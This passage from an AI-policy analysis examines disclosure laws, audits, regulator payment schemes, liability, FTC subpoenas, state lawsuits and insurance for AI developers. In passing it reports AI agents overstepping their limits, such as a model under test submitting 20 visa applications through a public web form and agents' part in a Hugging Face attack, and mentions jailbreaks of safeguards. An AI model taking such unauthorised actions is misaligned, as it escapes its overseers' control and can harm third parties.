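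SB 53 does much less to help buyers compare products. Each developer writes its own framework and chooses its own tests, and none has to report how often testers broke its safeguards. The state may publish information from incident reports only in anonymised, combined form, so buyers can learn that incidents happened but not whose models were involved. This confidentiality probably makes developers more willing to report fully, but it also means the published information gives customers no reason to switch developers.

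The EU's law comes closer to informing buyers because it requires developers to give firms that build on their models documentation of the models' capabilities and limits. A company that only uses a finished chatbot has no right to this documentation, and the only document about a model that the law itself requires every developer to publish is a summary of its training data.

The US government has also demanded incident reports, though its legal authority to do so is unclear. On 8 October 2026 Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form. The next day the company published an account of several incidents without naming the systems affected. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force,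 then declared that disclosing and repairing such incidents was a national security obligation for all AI companies. The statement specified no penalties. About a week later, MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reported that the task force was still considering mandatory reporting. The task force's recommendations are due around the start of February 2027.

Anthropic's disclosure thus contributed to a demand on its rivals within a day, much faster than customers could have pressed them. But the disclosure did so by alarming officials, which is closer to what Anthropic's critics accuse it of than to Daniela Amodei's account of how candour works.

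### Audits, and how to pay for them

A developer can comply with a duty to publish and still describe its safeguards too favourably. California's law requires the largest developers to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a model, but it doesn't require them to use any. An Illinois law does provide for audits.

The White House accord also provides for an outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*). Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord appoints no common auditor and specifies no single testing method, although the companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The auditors report to a committee of the company's board, and none of the accord's four layers of control requires the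 company to publish the auditors' findings.

A bank could still ask to see the auditor's report before signing a contract with a developer. But if two models were audited using different methods, the bank couldn't tell from two clean reports which model was safer. The accord acknowledges that turning its commitments into law may make sense as the technology develops.

In 2019, Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield made a more ambitious proposal to create a market of licensed private regulators. The government would set targets, such as a maximum rate of some dangerous failure, and AI companies would have to hire a licensed regulator to show that they had met them. Competition among the regulators might produce better detection methods than a government agency would develop alone.

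*Both eyes open*, by Bova, Di Stefano and Han, examined how a government should pay these regulators. Bounties fail in the study's model, even though paying regulators for each unsafe company they catch rewards only those whose methods work.

Suppose that thorough checking costs a regulator $1 million more than token checking. Thorough checking catches an unsafe company 60% of the time and token checking never does. With a bounty of $1.2 million, a thorough regulator facing an unsafe company can expect to earn $720,000, which doesn't cover the extra cost. (These are the study's illustrative values, with one unit set at $1 million.)

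A bounty of $10 million doesn't solve the problem, even though it raises the regulator's expected reward to $6 million. AI companies can see how thoroughly the regulator checks before they decide how careful to be. When the checks are thorough, the companies avoid violations, so the regulator finds none and loses $1 million. The regulator then cuts back to token checks, and the companies go back to taking risks. A larger bounty wouldn't change this, because the regulator collects nothing when it deters violations.

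Bova and colleagues propose "vigilant incentives", in which the government pays every regulator the $1.2 million upfront and takes it back from any that missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught. A thorough regulator keeps the payment because the companies it oversees behave safely, so it gains $200,000 overall. A regulator that makes only token checks loses the payment when the government discovers what it missed. The payment has to exceed the extra cost of thorough checking, but not by much.

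The scheme needs a government that can discover what the regulators missed, so it can't replace public expertise. If a danger rarely materialises, the government might not learn of the regulators' failure until a disaster happens. Vigilant payments can also deter too much. When the danger is low and skipping precautions would considerably speed up a useful product, strict regulators may slow down companies that society would be better off letting go ahead. In the model, a regulator that detects too much can be worse than one that detects 60% of violations. The results come from simulated companies and regulators that copy whoever is doing best, and no government has tried the scheme on AI developers.

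Bounties for jailbreaks may have a similar weakness. As a developer fixes the easy jailbreaks, skilled testers earn less per hour and may leave, although the developer still needs people to keep attacking the model. Paying some testers for their time as well as their results would reduce this problem.

### Why liability can reward ignorance

Liability is the most direct answer to third-party harm because it makes a developer pay the people its product injures. In the earlier example, the developer was $6 million short of funding a $10 million safeguard that would prevent $30 million of harm to strangers. If victims could recover at least a fifth of their losses, or $6 million, from the developer, the safeguard would pay for itself.

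Victims often can't recover that much, because they may not know that an AI model was involved or be able to prove that the developer was careless. Evidence that the developer knew about the flaw would help them. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that fear of lawsuits can deter developers from documenting risks, because a record "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence".

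Suppose victims would recover 10% of the $30 million if the developer had never investigated the flaw, and 25% if it had a report describing the flaw and had done nothing. A developer that doesn't investigate expects to pay $3 million. One that investigates and leaves the flaw alone expects to pay $7.5 million, so it would add the safeguard instead, at a net cost of $6 million. Liability then leads developers that know about the flaw to fix it, as intended, but a developer expects to spend less if it never investigates.

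Courts could correct this by treating a failure to test as careless in itself. If victims could also recover 25% from developers that hadn't investigated, developers would save nothing by not investigating and would do better to investigate and add the safeguard. A legal duty to test would have a similar effect. Disclosure laws and liability are more useful together than apart, because disclosure laws produce the records that liability claims rely on.

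Under the U.S. Federal Rules of Evidence, an injured person generally can't use a repair made after an accident to prove that the manufacturer was negligent. An AI developer can therefore strengthen a safeguard after an incident with less risk that the victim will use the change as evidence of negligence. The rule doesn't protect a report written before the accident that described the flaw, and an honest system card may contain such a description.

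### When a safety claim becomes evidence of deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can also act against developers that make deceptive claims to customers. Brinsa (2026) explained in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* that a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material, and that a company needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. A statement in a sales presentation that a company's AI agents are "sandboxed", or isolated from other systems, could be such a claim.

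The FTC began investigating AI companies in the summer of 2026, before OpenAI disclosed its models' part in the Hugging Face attack, so the disclosure can't have prompted the investigation. In mid-October a spokesperson confirmed that the agency had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The subpoenas are each more than 50 pages long and cover safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, citing an unnamed Axios source, reported that the agency also plans to question top executives. The FTC hasn't publicly accused either company of breaking the law.

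Investigators can compare a company's marketing with its incident records to find misleading claims. If a system card shows that testers broke a safeguard in 5% of attempts while the sales team calls the model secure, the card is evidence against the sales pitch. A rival that made the same pitch and published nothing would look better, but an investigator could subpoena its internal records. The rival would be protected only if it had no records, which again gives companies a reason not to look for problems.

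Regulators may also see evaluators' records. Brinsa reported that the FTC plans to request information from METR, so a developer that gives an evaluator access to its systems has to expect that a regulator may later read the evaluator's findings. That could make developers negotiate harder over access. It could also make evaluations more believable, because both sides know that a regulator may check them.

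#### The state lawsuits

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They all allege that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe but made design choices that put children and other vulnerable people in danger (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026). Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice and coaches people to commit suicide, and Arizona that it sometimes discourages teenagers from telling their parents things (Associated Press, *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them.

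These are allegations. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* noted that the states still have to prove OpenAI's practices broke consumer protection law, and that the wrongful-death cases they mention don't by themselves establish that the company is liable.

The states suing OpenAI want it to describe its products' risks clearly and to stop practices they consider deceptive, according to Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children*. Arkansas also wants a court to halt tests of advanced models until OpenAI has adequate safeguards. If the allegations are true, OpenAI erred by disclosing too little. A developer that had warned its customers plainly would be better placed to answer a charge of misleading them.

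But the suits also show how an admission can be used against the company that made it. Iowa and Nebraska cite the Hugging Face attack and other incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Kansas's complaint cites OpenAI's own admissions about them, according to Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI could hardly have hidden the Hugging Face attack, so admitting it probably did little to hurt the company in court. Admitting a failure that only its own staff had seen would hurt it more.

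Florida's earlier suit depends more heavily on internal records. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) alleges that the company concealed serious risks and suppressed internal safety warnings. If that is true, the concealment deserves punishment. The suit might lead other companies to act on their staff's warnings, but it might instead lead them to discourage staff from putting warnings in writing.

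Florida also wants the court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe, according to EPIC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. Developers could easily respond to such cases by dropping the word "safe" and adding long warnings to everything, like those in companies' stock-market filings. Customers would then have less false reassurance but not much more information. A court order to disclose specific facts, such as test results for self-harm conversations with teenagers, would help parents more than a general warning.

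Lawsuits can also put pressure on the defendant's rivals. In August, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over teenagers' addiction to social media, which included stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram. The measures bound only Meta, which quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar ones, Associated Press reported. A company that must adopt a costly safeguard gains if its rivals have to pay for it too. When Texas sued OpenAI over its safety claims, OpenAI also said it wanted policies that applied to the whole industry, "not just one company", according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*.

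### Safe harbours

A safe harbour for outside researchers would be a legal rule or promise that stops developers from suing them or closing their accounts for testing a model in good faith. Some security programmes already offer such protection, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave explain that it may not cover jailbreaks, which the programmes often exclude. This kind of safe harbour seems easy to justify because it would take nothing from the victims of a flaw and would make independent comparisons much easier. It would need conditions, such as keeping dangerous answers private, so that criminals couldn't claim to be researchers.

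Protecting developers is much more contentious. It could encourage them to investigate and publish flaws, but it would do so by reducing what victims can recover. The $10 million safeguard illustrates this difficulty.

| What the developer does | Expected cost with ordinary liability | If publishing the flaw brings immunity | If only publishing and fixing it brings immunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't investigate | $3 million | $3 million | $3 million |
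| Investigates and publishes, but doesn't fix | $7.5 million | Nothing | $7.5 million |
| Investigates, publishes and fixes | $6 million | $6 million | $6 million |

If publishing a flaw gives the developer immunity from liability, the developer publishes it but doesn't fix it, because it no longer has to pay anyone. Strangers might use the warning to protect themselves, but they would bear any remaining losses. If the developer must also fix the flaw to earn immunity, it goes back to not investigating, which is still the cheapest option.

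A duty to investigate would rule out the case in the first row. Ordinary liability would then lead the developer to fix the flaw, but immunity for publishing would remove that incentive. The best protection for developers may therefore cover only the report, not the harm. For instance, a court could refuse to admit a voluntary incident report as evidence but let victims prove the same facts in other ways. This would reduce the legal risk of writing the report, though it would also make some valid claims harder to win.

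A dispute over a state bill showed how little trust there is in broad protection from liability. In April 2026 OpenAI testified in favour of the bill, SB 3444, which would limit liability for mass harm traceable to the most advanced AI models. Anthropic lobbied against it from the start, and a spokesperson called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". OpenAI retreated from its support after a public backlash, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Opposing the bill went against Anthropic's narrow financial interest, since it builds the same kind of model and would have received the same protection. But it might have expected strict liability to hurt a careful developer less than its rivals.

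### What insurers could add

Insurance could turn liability for a rare disaster into a yearly premium. Suppose a developer has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of owing $1 billion in damages. An insurer would have to charge at least $1 million a year to cover that risk. If a new safeguard halved the chance, the insurer could cut the premium by up to $500,000, which would give the developer a reason to buy the safeguard even if no customer had heard of it.

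Compulsory insurance would matter most for small companies. The owners of the $150 million startup in the earlier example had a financial reason to spend only $15,000 a year preventing a $30 trillion catastrophe. If the law required $10 billion of cover, a fair premium for a one-in-10,000 risk would be $1 million a year. No insurer could cover the whole loss, so the premium would still be far below the expected damage of $3 billion a year, but it would make the owners take the danger much more seriously.

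Insurers can charge safer developers less only if they can tell a safe model from an unsafe one. Otherwise they have to charge both developers the same, and the careful one pays for the careless one's risk, as in Akerlof's market for used cars. Insurers therefore need audits and comparable tests, which both they and buyers lack. They also have no long record of AI-assisted attacks to help them set prices, as they do for house fires and car crashes. A single flaw in a popular model could also produce thousands of claims at once.

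Some insurers have tried to avoid the risk. In late 2025 several large American insurers, including AIG and W. R. Berkley, asked regulators for permission to offer business policies that exclude claims linked to AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026. There is much less public evidence that insurers give developers discounts for safeguards that are hard to jailbreak.

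These exclusions apply mainly to firms that use AI, so they could increase demand for reliable models, though their drafters probably didn't intend this. A travel agency whose policy no longer covers its chatbot's mistakes has to bear those losses itself, so it has more reason to pay for a reliable model and to read what the developer discloses about the model's failures. An exclusion offers no similar benefit to a stranger who is attacked with the help of a jailbroken model. If the developer is uninsured and too small to pay, the victim may recover nothing even after winning in court.
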